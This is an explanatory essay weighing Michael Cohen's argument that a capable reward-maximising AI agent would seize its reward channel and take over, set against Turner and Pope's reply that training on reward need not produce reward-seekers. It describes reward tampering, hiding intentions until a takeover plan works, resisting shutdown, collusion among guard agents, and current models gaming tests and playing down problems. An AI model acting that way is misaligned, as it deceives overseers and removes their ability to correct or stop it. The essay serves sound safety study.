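# Would an AI agent that found a reliable way to take over carry it out? The argument from reward maximisation and its assumptions

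## Background: reward, long-term planning and what counts as a takeover

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts, receives a number called the reward that rates how well it is doing, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that brings higher reward. Some computer scientists think this becomes dangerous once the agent is capable enough and plans far enough ahead. They argue that such an agent would collect the most reward by seizing control of the process that gives out the reward and making sure nobody could take it back. Michael Cohen, who worked on the problem at Oxford and then at the University of California, Berkeley, has set out the argument in several papers, with co-authors including Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Much of the dispute over the argument depends on the meaning of a few words that people ordinarily use loosely.

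### How reinforcement learning works

A trainer can teach a dog to sit by giving it a treat whenever it sits on command. The dog does not know beforehand what the treats depend on, so it tries things and does more of whatever it was doing just before a treat arrived. Reinforcement learning trains a program in a similar way, using numbers as rewards. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes a loop in which the program sends out actions, gets back observations and rewards, learns from its own record how actions lead to later rewards, and picks its next actions accordingly.

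In a 2022 article in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter trace the problem of learning to maximise reward to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson asked how a doctor with two untested treatments should assign them to a series of patients to cure the most. Choosing a treatment is the action and a cured patient is the reward. The doctor has to risk giving some patients the worse treatment to find out which one works, and an agent in an unfamiliar environment faces the same trade-off.

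A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in every situation it may face. "Sit when told to, otherwise wander" is a policy for a dog. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network that takes in what the agent has observed so far and outputs an action. Training is a search through possible policies for one that collects a lot of reward.

What counts in that search is the total, and the next reward is only one part of it. A chess program may get its reward only when the game ends, so it has to choose dozens of moves that bring nothing in themselves. Engineers usually give later rewards less weight than earlier ones. They fix a discount factor, written γ, between 0 and 1, and multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ to the power t. The total is then

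r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

If each step is a day and the discount factor γ is 0.9, a reward due in a month counts for about 4% as much as the same reward today. If γ is 0.999, it counts for about 97% as much, and a reward due in a year still counts for more than two thirds as much. The closer γ is to 1, the longer the agent's horizon, which is how far into the future reward affects its choices.

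Designers can also cut off the horizon outright by dividing the agent's activity into episodes. An episode is a bounded stretch of activity whose reward the agent adds up separately from later rewards. If each game of chess is one episode, an agent that maximises reward within the episode gains nothing by losing one game to win the next ten.

Since the agent cannot be sure how its actions will turn out, it uses the expected total reward, which is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. "Expects" and "aims" refer to this kind of calculation, not to feelings. Reinforcement learners with long horizons are the main present-day example of a wider class called long-term planning agents, which Cohen, Kolt and colleagues propose to regulate in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024). Such an agent is an algorithm built to prefer one plan to another when it expects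 that plan to serve a given goal better over a long horizon, and the goal can be something other than reward.

### The task, the reward and the reward channel

The designers of an agent want it to do some task. They cannot put the task itself into the program, so they put in a reward that stands for it. The reward reaches the agent through the reward channel, which is the physical and human process that decides, records and delivers the reward.

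Cohen's standard illustration is a thought experiment in which a magic box always accurately displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera is pointed at the box, a character-recognition program reads the number from the image, and a wire carries it to the agent as its reward. Even with the problem of knowing what is good solved, the designers still depend on a camera and a wire to deliver the reward.

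| | Task | Reward | Reward channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Sit on command | A treat | The owner's eyes and hand, the treat jar |
| Magic box | Make the world better | The number the agent receives | Box, camera, reading program, wire |
| Chatbot in training | Give good answers | A score for each answer | Human raters, or a program that predicts their ratings, and the computer memory that holds the score |

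As long as nothing interferes with the channel that delivers the reward, an agent gets high reward when it does the task well, so an observer could not tell which of the two it is pursuing. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) calls the reward a message and the thing it reports on the referent, and the agent receives only the message.

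This difficulty does not appear in textbook theory, which assumes that the source of reward is outside the environment in which the agent acts. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that this assumption is false for a general agent in the real world. The computer that stores the reward is part of that agent's environment, and a capable enough agent could act on it.

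An agent can earn high reward without doing the intended task in two ways. It may exploit a badly specified reward, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a company whose lawyers find legal ways to avoid a tax. Or the agent may take control of the reward channel and set the reward itself, which they call reward tampering and compare to a company that tries to influence the legal process. Specifying the reward better helps against hacking but does little against tampering, since the agent then overwrites the reward whatever rule the designers wrote. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) ask whether sufficiently capable agents will always find ways to bypass their intended objectives by shortcutting the reward signal.

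"Illicit maximisation" is a descriptive label, not an established term, for getting high reward by a route the designers did not approve, especially by seizing the reward channel.

### Being trained by reward and aiming at reward

During training, a procedure outside the agent uses reward to adjust the agent's neural network, so that whatever preceded high reward becomes more likely. What the trained network pursues, if anything, is a separate question.

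Bengio and colleagues recount a small experiment in which researchers trained an agent on a video game and rewarded it if and only if it collected a coin, which always lay at the end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level anyway. Although the reward was specified correctly, the agent had learned to pursue something else that coincided with it in training.

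A reward maximiser is an agent that picks whichever plan it expects to bring the most reward. The agent in the coin game was trained with reward but was not a reward maximiser, or at least not a competent one. Some researchers hold that training on reward seldom produces reward maximisers. If they are right, the takeover argument does not apply to most of the systems that companies build this way.

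It is hard to tell whether today's language models are reward maximisers. On the podcast of the Center for AI Policy, Cohen said that chatbots trained on human feedback are reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones", since most of their ability came from imitating human text. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says that current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test answers straight into their code or playing down problems in their work. The essay describes this pattern as still somewhat incoherent. It could come from an early reward maximiser or from a system that has merely picked up a collection of bad habits.

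### What counts as a takeover

An agent takes over when it gains enough control over people and infrastructure that humans can no longer stop or correct it. An agent that deletes a database, lies about a test result or breaks out of the machine meant to contain it has misbehaved, perhaps badly, but it has not taken over if its operators can still switch it off.

Official definitions of the related term "loss of control" differ on whether humans could regain control. In the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), the risk is that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Under the International AI Safety Report's definition, there must also be "no clear path to regaining control". In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues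 (2025) read the European wording as leaving room for recovery and the report's wording as nearly ruling it out. They sort such events by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. A "deviation" is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, while "strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as with human extinction.

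Takeover, as defined here, is about persistence and could in principle leave everyone alive. Cohen and Hutter think it would not, because the agent would compete with humans for all usable energy to guard its reward, but that further claim needs its own defence.

Takeover also differs from a gradual process in which people hand over so many decisions that oversight stops being practical. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) follow the International AI Safety Report in calling this passive loss of control. They distinguish it from active loss of control, in which a system works against human oversight. They focus on active cases because a system that resists correction is much harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable.

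In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen argues that an agent able to overwrite its own reward would still need to take over, because people would otherwise notice and switch it off, and it would then receive no reward. As an invented example, suppose an agent can receive at most 1 unit of reward a day, earns 0.8 a day by doing its job, and counts each day's reward equally over ten years, or 3,650 days.

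- Doing the job throughout brings 2,920.
- Overwriting the reward, with the operators pulling the plug after ten days, brings 10.
- Overwriting the reward when nobody can pull the plug brings 3,650.

Tampering without takeover is by far the worst of these. With a horizon of five days, the job brings 4, tampering brings 5, and what the operators do on day ten makes no difference. A short horizon keeps the incentive to cheat but removes the reason to guard against shutdown, which is why the takeover argument concerns agents that plan over a long time. Cohen accepts that a sufficiently short-sighted agent should not try to take over.

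Bengio and colleagues conclude that a long-horizon reward maximiser that cannot yet escape shutdown has a strong incentive to do its job well and hide what it would do later. Until it could escape, its behaviour would look just like that of a safe system.

### The argument in short

On the Center for AI Policy podcast, Cohen summarised the argument. His premises were that advanced reinforcement learners will probably be extremely good at maximising reward, and that truly maximising expected reward requires eliminating potential threats to it. He concluded that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably try to eliminate anything that could stop it from getting maximal reward. That includes humans, since they can withhold reward, repair the reward channel or turn the machine off.

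Cohen called this version "not quite careful enough" but maintained that it is basically correct. One weakness is that "maximising" can mean different things in the two premises. In the first, it can mean only scoring very highly, which a well-trained agent might do without considering reward in its plans. The second requires an agent that plans for reward itself and will go to great lengths for the last small gain in probability. The careful version is in Cohen's 2022 paper with Hutter and Osborne, and Cohen counts six assumptions behind it in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The argument is also conditional. Cohen told the podcast that it describes a class of possible agents, not how likely anyone is to build one.

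The argument that a reward-maximising agent would take over if it could is strong for AIXI, Hutter's mathematical design for an idealised agent. AIXI weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and is far too demanding to run. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) argue in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that AIXI would probably learn what determines its reward, such as which key somebody presses at a certain computer. If a policy existed that let it take over the world and set its reward to the maximum, AIXI would find and execute it. This argument relies on AIXI being designed to maximise reward and always finding the best plan if there is one. We cannot assume either about a system that engineers actually train.

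So people who accept the reasoning about AIXI can still disagree about whether a real agent aims at reward, or whether reward only shaped it into something with other aims or no real aims. They can also disagree about whether takeover is the best plan for an agent that does aim at reward. The agent in the example above already collects 2,920 of a possible 3,650 by working, and it could lose nearly all of that if a takeover attempt failed. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay on systems that pursue reward and similar marks of success, attributes much of the danger to routes other than a direct takeover by the system itself.

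Another question is whether the agent can find a plan that works, and know that it works, before trying it. Experiments offer limited help here, since nobody can responsibly give a capable agent a real opportunity to take over. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and graded the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. They add that realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to run responsibly.

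## The case that a capable reward maximiser would take over

Nobody can safely settle by experiment whether a capable reward maximiser would take over, so those who make the takeover argument rely on deduction. They start with an agent that has unlimited computing power, because the reasoning is simplest in that case, and then work out how much of it applies to an agent that somebody could build.

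### AIXI, the idealised case

Each of the hypotheses that AIXI weighs is a computer program, which takes in everything the agent has done and observed so far and returns probabilities for the next observation and reward. The shorter the program, the more weight the hypothesis starts with. After every step AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule:

new weight = old weight × p ÷ q

Here p is the probability that the hypothesis assigned to what actually happened, and q is the weighted average of that probability over all hypotheses. AIXI then calculates the total reward each possible policy would bring under each hypothesis, averages these totals by weight, and follows the policy with the highest average.

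Suppose an operator presses 1 for good work and 0 for bad, and AIXI can see the keyboard. One hypothesis is that reward follows the quality of the work, with a 1% rate of random error. Another is that reward follows the key. The quality hypothesis starts with 1,000 times the weight of the key hypothesis. When the operator presses the wrong key, the reward follows the key, which was certain under the key hypothesis but had only a 1% chance under the quality hypothesis. Each slip therefore shifts the odds towards the key hypothesis by a factor of 100, and after two slips it is ahead by at least 10 to 1.

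AIXI's list of hypotheses must include the key hypothesis if a computer with access to random numbers could in principle simulate the world. Cohen and colleagues argued in 2021 that this hypothesis will probably end up with most of the weight, because it is also true. Once it does, a reliable enough policy of taking over and securing maximal reward for the rest of AIXI's lifetime beats honest work, so AIXI carries it out.

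More careful design does not stop AIXI from cheating, because every reward channel is part of the world. Carelessness is therefore not the only reason an agent might cheat, though one could read every entry in the researcher Victoria Krakovna's bibliography of programs that "hacked" their objectives as a case of sloppy design.

But AIXI has its goal, the true hypothesis and the best plan by definition. An argument about real agents needs an assumption for each of these.

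### Two models of where reward comes from

Cohen and colleagues made the argument about advanced agents in general in their 2022 paper, which concerns agents that learn about their goal from what they observe. Such an agent starts without an accurate model of its surroundings. Programmers can write code that specifies the effect of every move in chess, but, as Cohen said on Hear This Idea, "I don't have a program for the real world." The agent has to learn what brings reward from its own experience.

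In the magic box example, two explanations fit everything the agent has seen. Reward might equal the number the box displays, or it might equal the number the camera records. Cohen calls the first explanation the distal model, because the box is far from the agent's computation, and the second the proximal model, because the camera is closer to it. Other proximal models are possible, such as one in which reward equals the number that travels down the wire, but these two are enough to show the problem.

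While nothing comes between the box and the camera, both models make the same predictions, and a longer record does not help to choose between them. An experiment does. The agent can get a piece of paper with a different number on it in front of the lens. With invented figures:

| | Box displays | Camera sees | Distal model predicts | Proximal model predicts | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
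| Every day so far | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| With the paper in place | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The agent now remembers receiving 1 while the box displayed 0.6, so the distal model is false. From then on it picks actions that raise the number its camera records, and how good the world is matters to it only so far as it affects that number.

The agent may conclude that its designers were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself. According to Cohen and colleagues, no observation can refute this, because any reward the agent receives has to come through the reward channel, whereas evidence can count against the model the designers intended. The same problem arises if a person replaces the box and types in how satisfied they are. The agent could model reward as following either the person's satisfaction or what gets typed, and every typing error favours the second model.

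One of the podcast's hosts wondered whether training could remove the problem if the designers occasionally put paper in front of the camera and pressed a button to mark those rewards as invalid. Cohen replied that the button would become part of a slightly longer proximal model, in which reward equals what the camera sees as long as nobody is pressing the button. That model fits the record as well as the old one did. Enough such exceptions might make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to take seriously, and Cohen said he would be interested to see people investigate this.

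### The six assumptions

A real agent might never think of the experiment, or might run it and be unable to use the result. Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* lists the six assumptions that rule out these possibilities.

| | Assumption, in simplified wording | Step it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a human | The agent thinks of the proximal model |
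| 2 | It probably understands what learning costs and brings, and acts on that | It runs a test when the test is worth it |
| 3 | It probably has no large built-in bias towards the distal model | The proximal model is plausible enough to test |
| 4 | A test that separates the models is possible, and cheap whichever model is true | The agent tests, and drops the distal model |
| 5 | If no conceivable theoretical argument rules a feat out, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably do it | Some way to seize the reward channel for good exists |
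| 6 | A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker player in any game it is possible to win | Humans cannot stop it |

For assumption 1, Cohen gives the example of an agent that talks with a depressed patient. It could hardly outperform a human therapist unless it was at least as good at thinking of possible causes of the depression. The assumption also has to mean that the agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from and uses them to decide what to do. Cohen has acknowledged that the wording does not make this clear. Anyone who thinks that training on reward seldom produces agents that pursue reward will reject the argument at this assumption.

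Assumption 2 is about the value of information. A test that takes little effort is worthwhile if the two models are comparably plausible and the agent will be acting for years, but not if one model is a billion times more likely than the other and only the next five rewards count. Cohen has designed a theoretical agent that would not plan this way, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that would.

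AIXI gives a way to estimate how large a bias would defeat assumption 3, because each extra binary digit in the shortest program for a hypothesis halves its starting weight. An agent that has only seen chess positions can describe its world briefly as a board on which winning brings reward. To state the proximal model, it would have to add a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records the result. Thirty extra digits would put the odds at about a billion to one against that model, and Cohen agrees that a chess agent would probably never bother with it. An agent whose work involves computers and cameras already includes them in its description of the world, so it might need only a few more digits to say that reward comes from one of them. Five extra digits would put the odds at 32 to 1. Neural networks do not compute program lengths, so these figures only illustrate the reasoning, and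 the actual bias of a trained network is an empirical question.

Developers could try to keep their agents in small artificial worlds like the chess board. Google DeepMind did something like this with AlphaTensor, which searches for faster ways to multiply matrices and needs to know nothing else. Cohen points out that a human had to see that this problem was worth solving. A very advanced agent could pick such problems better than people can, so developers would have less reason to pick them for it. Cohen also expects developers to build many agents on top of ready-made models of the real world. He compares an agent that dismissed the proximal model without evidence to a dogmatic person, who is likely to be wrong about many other things too. This comparison seems weaker than his other points, since an agent could have one useful prejudice without being dogmatic in general.

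The horizon matters most in assumption 4. The agent described earlier earns 0.8 a day out of a possible 1 and counts every day equally over ten years. Suppose it thinks the proximal model has a 10% chance of being true, and that if the model is true, it could find a safe way to collect the full 1. Learning whether the model is true is then worth about 0.1 × 0.2 × 3,649, or 73 units, while the test loses at most one day's reward of 0.8. With a horizon of five days, learning this is worth 0.08 and the test is not worth running.

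The test also has to go unnoticed. If the operators would switch the agent off when they caught it, a 2.5% chance of being caught would lower its expected reward by about 73 units and cancel the whole benefit. Cohen would reply that this objection assumes no other test would sacrifice less reward, and that anyone who claims this about an extremely advanced agent bears the burden of proof. He doubts that human operators could rule out every experiment that sacrifices little reward.

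Assumptions 5 and 6 concern power. Cohen accepts that taking over the world appears hard. He does not expect merely human-level AI to manage it, although such AI might help create something that could. Assumption 6 is close to true by definition, because he uses "sufficiently advanced" to mean capable enough to take over the world. Even if both assumptions hold, the agent might not be able to tell beforehand that its plan would work.

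People might use other AI agents to guard against a takeover. Cohen replies that if the guards are also reward maximisers, the most advanced agent can offer to secure maximal reward for all of them, and they have no reason to refuse. He expects evenly matched agents to cooperate too, since a system for deflecting comets, for example, would protect both of their rewards. Designers could instead set two agents against each other, so that one gains only when the other loses. Cohen compares relying on this to having two people shoot at the same basketball hoop from opposite sides and hoping that the balls collide above it every time. These arguments don't apply to a guard that has no reward to secure.

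Some of the assumptions matter more than others. A host asked Cohen whether the argument needed the two models, since even an agent that fully accepted the distal model might worry about being interrupted. Cohen answered that such an agent would do good by construction, because the box measures how good the world is, though it might still seek power to make sure that things went well. If its reward depended on a person's actual satisfaction, it might not even do that, since the person might object to a takeover. He said it was critical to the argument that the agent consider that reward may come from a very proximal process, and that it have some available way to gain power. These conditions correspond to assumptions 1, 3 and 5. The argument could hold without assumptions 2 and 4 if the agent could reach the proximal model by thinking and skip the test.

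### From a secure signal to human extinction

If the agent has learned that only the number the camera sees counts, it could put a "1" in front of the lens and seal the room to keep people out. When a host suggested that this would be enough, Cohen asked what would happen if a comet came, a threat that sealing the room would not remove.

He imagined an agent that could raise its chance of receiving maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. At 1 unit a day, a million years of full reward is about 365 million units, so the improvement is worth about 330 units, or eleven months of full reward. With a discount factor of 0.999 per day, all future reward adds up to only 1,000 units and the same improvement is worth 0.0009 units. That is still a gain, and a strict maximiser takes any gain it can get without giving up other reward.

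The chance of an interruption never reaches zero. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter mention asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference as things that could damage the camera, and they argue that more energy can always reduce the danger. The agent would therefore try to use all the usable energy on Earth to protect its camera. People need some of that energy to grow food. On this account, they would die because they lost a competition for resources, even if the agent had no hostility towards them.

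Cohen thinks the agent would not try to avoid all this by rewriting its own program to count itself as satisfied. The agent rates every action by its effect on the number the camera records, and changing the program would not raise that number. Once the agent was almost certain of maximal reward, altering its own computer would also risk breaking something that worked.

A reader of Cohen's essay accepted that advanced agents might interfere with their reward, but could not see how catastrophe followed from the six assumptions alone. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* bases the step from interference to catastrophe on just two assumptions, presumably 5 and 6. Those two establish that the agent could probably win a contest with humanity, but not that it would start one or continue until nothing was left for anyone else.

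To reach that conclusion, the argument must also assume that the agent sees no drawback to using energy. People feel that effort is bad in itself, but Cohen says it is unclear how to build this feeling into an agent that only maximises reward. The assumption is plausible for a pure reward maximiser but false for an agent whose training left it with any other concern.

The argument also requires that more resources keep making the agent safer, even after counting the dangers of getting them. Cohen doesn't expect the agent to rewrite its program, because an agent that is nearly certain of its reward would avoid doing things that have never been done before. For the same reason, it might hesitate to use the planet's whole energy supply to defend itself. Cohen could reply that a careful agent would find a safe way to do it, but assumptions 5 and 6 are only that the agent can probably succeed.

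Finally, trying to take over has to be better for the agent than not trying. An agent that already controls the world risks little by building another comet shield, but one that still works for people could lose a steady supply of reward if its attempt failed. Whether it should try depends on its reliability threshold, the chance of success above which an attempt is better than continuing to work. Cohen now allows for this. In *The loss of control of AI*, the abstract of a talk he gave in March 2026, Cohen (2026) writes that reinforcement learners have an incentive to secure complete control over their reward "if they can confidently do so".

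So the reader's objection is logically sound. The six assumptions lead to an agent that would prefer permanent control of its reward channel if it could get that control safely. Human extinction follows only if the agent strictly maximises reward, gives no weight to anything else and has a good enough chance of success. An agent content with a 99.9% chance of keeping its reward might still take over, but it would have no reason to seize all the available energy.

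### Goals other than reward

Cohen and colleagues widen the argument in their 2024 article in *Science*. They first argue that if developers tell an advanced system to maximise its reward and at some point withhold that reward, the system has a strong incentive to take humans out of the loop when it gets the opportunity. They then say that long-term planning agents more generally have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control. There are two ways to get from the narrower claim to the wider one, and one is stronger than the other.

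Some agents would learn their goal from information other than reward, such as the choices of a human demonstrator. Cohen's essay discusses a scheme in which people rate imaginary histories of an agent's actions and subsequent observations. If the agent in one of these histories secretly launched helper programs that made its observations look normal, the raters would see nothing wrong and would give the history a good score. The agent could only learn from such scores to bring about whatever looks good to someone who sees its actions and observations, so it would have a reason to launch such helpers. Cohen concludes that the type of information is not the central issue, because any information about the goal has to reach the agent by some physical process, and an agent that learns how the world works will consider the possibility that its goal is to control that process.

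Other agents might have a fixed goal that nobody gives them information about. The two-model argument does not apply to them, but an older argument developed by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro does. An agent with a goal is likely to seek power, since power makes almost any goal easier to achieve. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that nearly any goal gives an agent some reason to preserve itself and become more capable.

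This second route supports the worry about takeover whether or not training on reward produces agents that pursue reward, as long as it produces agents that plan far ahead for something. But the conclusion is less definite. A reward maximiser can always use a little more security for its reward channel, while how useful power is to an agent with another goal depends on what the goal is and when the agent can regard it as achieved. An agent that has to finish a proof by Friday has much less to gain from controlling the power grid than one that wants to produce as many proofs as possible, forever.

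### Good behaviour until a plan is ready

In the 2022 argument the agent discovers by experiment what determines its reward, whereas in Bengio and colleagues' version it can work this out by reasoning. Developers watch an agent closely during training, so it may never have had a chance to tamper with its reward. But an agent that understands how reinforcement learning runs on its computer can see that all its past successes led to a high value in a certain memory location. A simpler agent would associate high reward with satisfying people's requests. The more capable agent could conclude that writing to the memory location is enough, and that doing so would give it maximal reward at every step, even when it could not do what people asked.

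Bengio and colleagues call this the uniquely correct way for the agent to generalise from its training, because under mild assumptions tampering brings the most reward in the long run. They add that a trained agent keeps acting for the reward it anticipates even if nobody gives it any after training. To work this out in advance, the agent would need a deep understanding of computing and machine learning. AI companies are trying to build systems with that understanding because they want AI to do AI research.

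The paper compares such an agent to a bear. A trainer can teach a cub to do tricks in exchange for fish, but a full-grown grizzly can take the fish out of the trainer's hand. The comparison assumes that the agent wants reward as a bear wants fish, which critics of the argument dispute. A bear likes fish before anyone trains it, but a neural network would have to acquire a liking for a number in a memory cell through training, which may not happen.

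Bengio and colleagues are persuasive about when an agent that does pursue reward would try to take over. To secure electricity and replacement parts for as long as it wanted reward, the agent might have to control much of society and the economy. Until it had a workable plan for that, it would hide its intentions and gather power. It might do its present work only to avoid suspicion, since it could collect so much more reward after a takeover.

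Bengio and colleagues point out that if an agent knew a newer version was about to replace it, it might act rather than wait until it was certain its plan would work. An agent with a week left would have little reward to lose by failing. They suggest that developers could in principle fake such a situation to reveal hidden aims, but only with extreme care and inside a sealed-off computing environment.

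The 2024 *Science* article concludes that experiments on sufficiently capable long-term planning agents are unlikely to reveal their dangerous tendencies, so it proposes that developers should not be allowed to build such agents. If that is right, the case for expecting a takeover has to rest on the argument's assumptions and on what weaker agents do when they try to cheat and get caught.

### How likely Cohen thinks the assumptions are to hold

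In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, written for a charitable fund's essay prize on the risks of AI, Cohen imagines a world in which at least ten groups run extremely advanced agents without trying to avoid any of the six assumptions. For each assumption, he estimates the probability that it fails for at least a certain share of those agents.

| Assumption | Cohen's probability that it fails for at least the stated share of agents |
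|---|---|
| 1. Human-level hypotheses | 10% that it fails for 5% of agents |
| 2. Rational choice about what to learn | 40% that it fails for 40%; 10% for 80%; 5% for 90% |
| 3. No large bias to the distal model | 25% that it fails for 35%; 10% for 75%; 3% for 90% |
| 4. Cheap experiments | 30% that it fails for 30%; 10% for 70%; 3% for 90% |
| 5. The feat is possible | 15% that it fails for 10% |
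| 6. The better player wins | 5% that it fails for 1% |

These estimates come from one author, Cohen, who warns readers that they are not his true beliefs. He made them optimistic to show that the danger is large even then. He gives a 10% chance that every agent violates at least one assumption, which survival would require in this world. He adds a 48% chance that laws or some powerful group stop dangerous AI, and a 3% chance that hardly anyone is careless enough to build it. Assuming, again optimistically, that these three routes to survival never overlap, they add up to 61%. That leaves at least a 39% chance of an existential catastrophe if somebody deploys human-level AI by 2070.

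Cohen's 39% is an estimate of the chance that, among many agents run by many groups over an unlimited time, at least one will satisfy all six assumptions. It is not the chance that a given agent would take over, so someone who thought most advanced agents would be harmless could still arrive at a high figure. Cohen also assumes that catastrophe follows whenever the six assumptions hold, which rules out an agent that satisfies all of them but still finds an attempt too risky.

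Cohen mostly doubts assumptions 2, 3 and 4, which cover how the agent learns what its reward depends on. His critics mostly doubt other points. Some deny that the agent would pursue reward, but Cohen treats this as part of assumption 1 and considers it nearly certain. None of the six assumptions covers whether takeover would be worth the risk.

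## The case that training on reward does not make an agent pursue reward

AI safety researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope think that people who expect an agent trained with reward to pursue reward are confusing the tool that shapes the agent with the agent's goal. Turner wrote his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory and held the common view that such agents would pursue reward until conversations with Pope changed his mind. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, and that nothing in this process requires the agent to represent or want reward.

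### What reward does to a network

REINFORCE is one of the simplest algorithms of the kind Turner discusses. After the agent acts, the algorithm changes the weights of its network by this rule:

change in weights = step size × reward × the direction that makes the action more likely

Suppose a robot that sees trash puts it in the bin half the time and otherwise wanders off. Whenever it uses the bin, a person presses a button that sends a reward of 1. If a single weight sets the logarithm of the odds of using the bin and the step size is 1, the first reward raises the chance of using the bin from 50% to 62%, and the second raises it to 71%. The reward only multiplies the change to the weight, and it is applied from outside the network. The network does not have to receive the reward as an input, predict it or represent it.

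Turner compares this to going out for pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to eating the pizza, such as the thought that the pizza shop is nearby. Few of those thoughts were about reward. If someone went because pizza would set off their reward circuitry, the reward would strengthen that thought too, and they might gradually become motivated mainly by reward. Turner accepts that an agent could become a reward maximiser this way, but it would most easily happen to one that already acts for the sake of reward.

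If the robot later learns that the button produces its reward, it can predict that pressing the button would make it press the button more often in future. Turner sees no reason why it would want that. Training has strengthened its habits of noticing, grabbing and binning trash, and those habits didn't include thinking about getting reward.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. An agent can collect a great deal of reward and still not be a reward optimiser in this sense, as would be true of the robot if it left the button alone and went on cleaning.

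### Evolution, drugs and the wish to stay the same

Training selects for policies that collect a lot of reward. Turner argues that such policies need not aim at reward, just as people do not spend their lives trying to spread their genes even though evolution selected for animals that spread theirs. Training also selects for policies that pursue anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets reward only at a goal that is also the only red object in the room, training selects equally for reaching reward, the goal and red things.

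He makes a similar point with a robot that always trains in a blue room. He argues that nobody expects it to end up wanting blue walls, so we shouldn't expect it to want reward either. This comparison is weaker because thinking about what brings reward would often help the robot choose an action, while thinking about the walls would not, since they are blue whatever it does.

Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table of how much future reward each situation leads to and passes these values back from each situation to the ones before it. If a drug a hundred steps away, on the other side of the world, brought a reward of 1,000, and the discount factor were 0.99, the drug would add about 366 to the value of the agent's present situation. The agent would set off to get it unless something nearer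 was worth more. Turner points out that such guarantees depend on covering all the possibilities, and that a real agent that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself.

People can foresee that a drug would feel extremely rewarding and still refuse it. Turner explains that they have come to care about particular things, such as their dogs, and can see that addiction would make them stop looking after their dogs. A capable robot that cared about clean rooms would likewise foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that pressed buttons, so it would leave the button alone to protect its goal.

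The example of drugs is weaker evidence than it seems that people don't pursue reward. In the discussion below Turner's later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), one commenter suggested that people mostly refuse drugs because drugs are a bad way to get reward over a lifetime. A reward maximiser with a long horizon would also refuse heroin for that reason. Another commenter pointed to obesity, which spread as manufacturers learned to make food more rewarding. To find out whether people refuse drugs to protect their long-term reward or because they don't pursue reward, one would have to offer them a harmless source of intense reward and see how many declined.

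In 2022 Turner still expected intelligent agents to have some desire for reward, though a weaker, secondary one. He accepted that AIXI would kill everyone to secure its reward, but thought this had little bearing on agents that engineers train. He also allowed that training on many different tasks might strengthen an agent's thoughts about reward, since those thoughts would be useful in every task.

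Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. He had argued that a desire for reward could become an agent's main goal only if it formed early in training, when the agent would not yet know what reward was. But a language model has already read about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce them spontaneously.

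### Cohen's reply: unfamiliar games

Cohen answers this case in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. He first concedes that an agent that wants to win at chess, and has no interest in reward, could collect reward at a superhuman rate if only winning brought reward. Unlike that agent, one that wanted reward might wonder whether anything besides winning would bring it.

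Most valuable work is less like chess than like a task whose rules the worker has to discover. Cohen imagines an agent that is repeatedly given a new video game and plays each one 50 times. To do well overall, it has to use the early rounds to learn what produces reward and the later rounds to produce it. He asked Turner and Pope on Twitter how they would describe competent play in the first round, if not as testing ideas about where reward comes from. The reply was that the agent could, like people, start with expectations about what counts as success in a game and revise them as it plays.

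Cohen argues that if reward is the agent's evidence of success, then working out what success is and achieving it is the same as working out what causes reward and causing it. He adds that an agent that had used this strategy successfully in new games would at least consider it elsewhere, and would find that it worked there too. He concludes that an agent can do extremely well across many settings only by deliberately trying to get reward.

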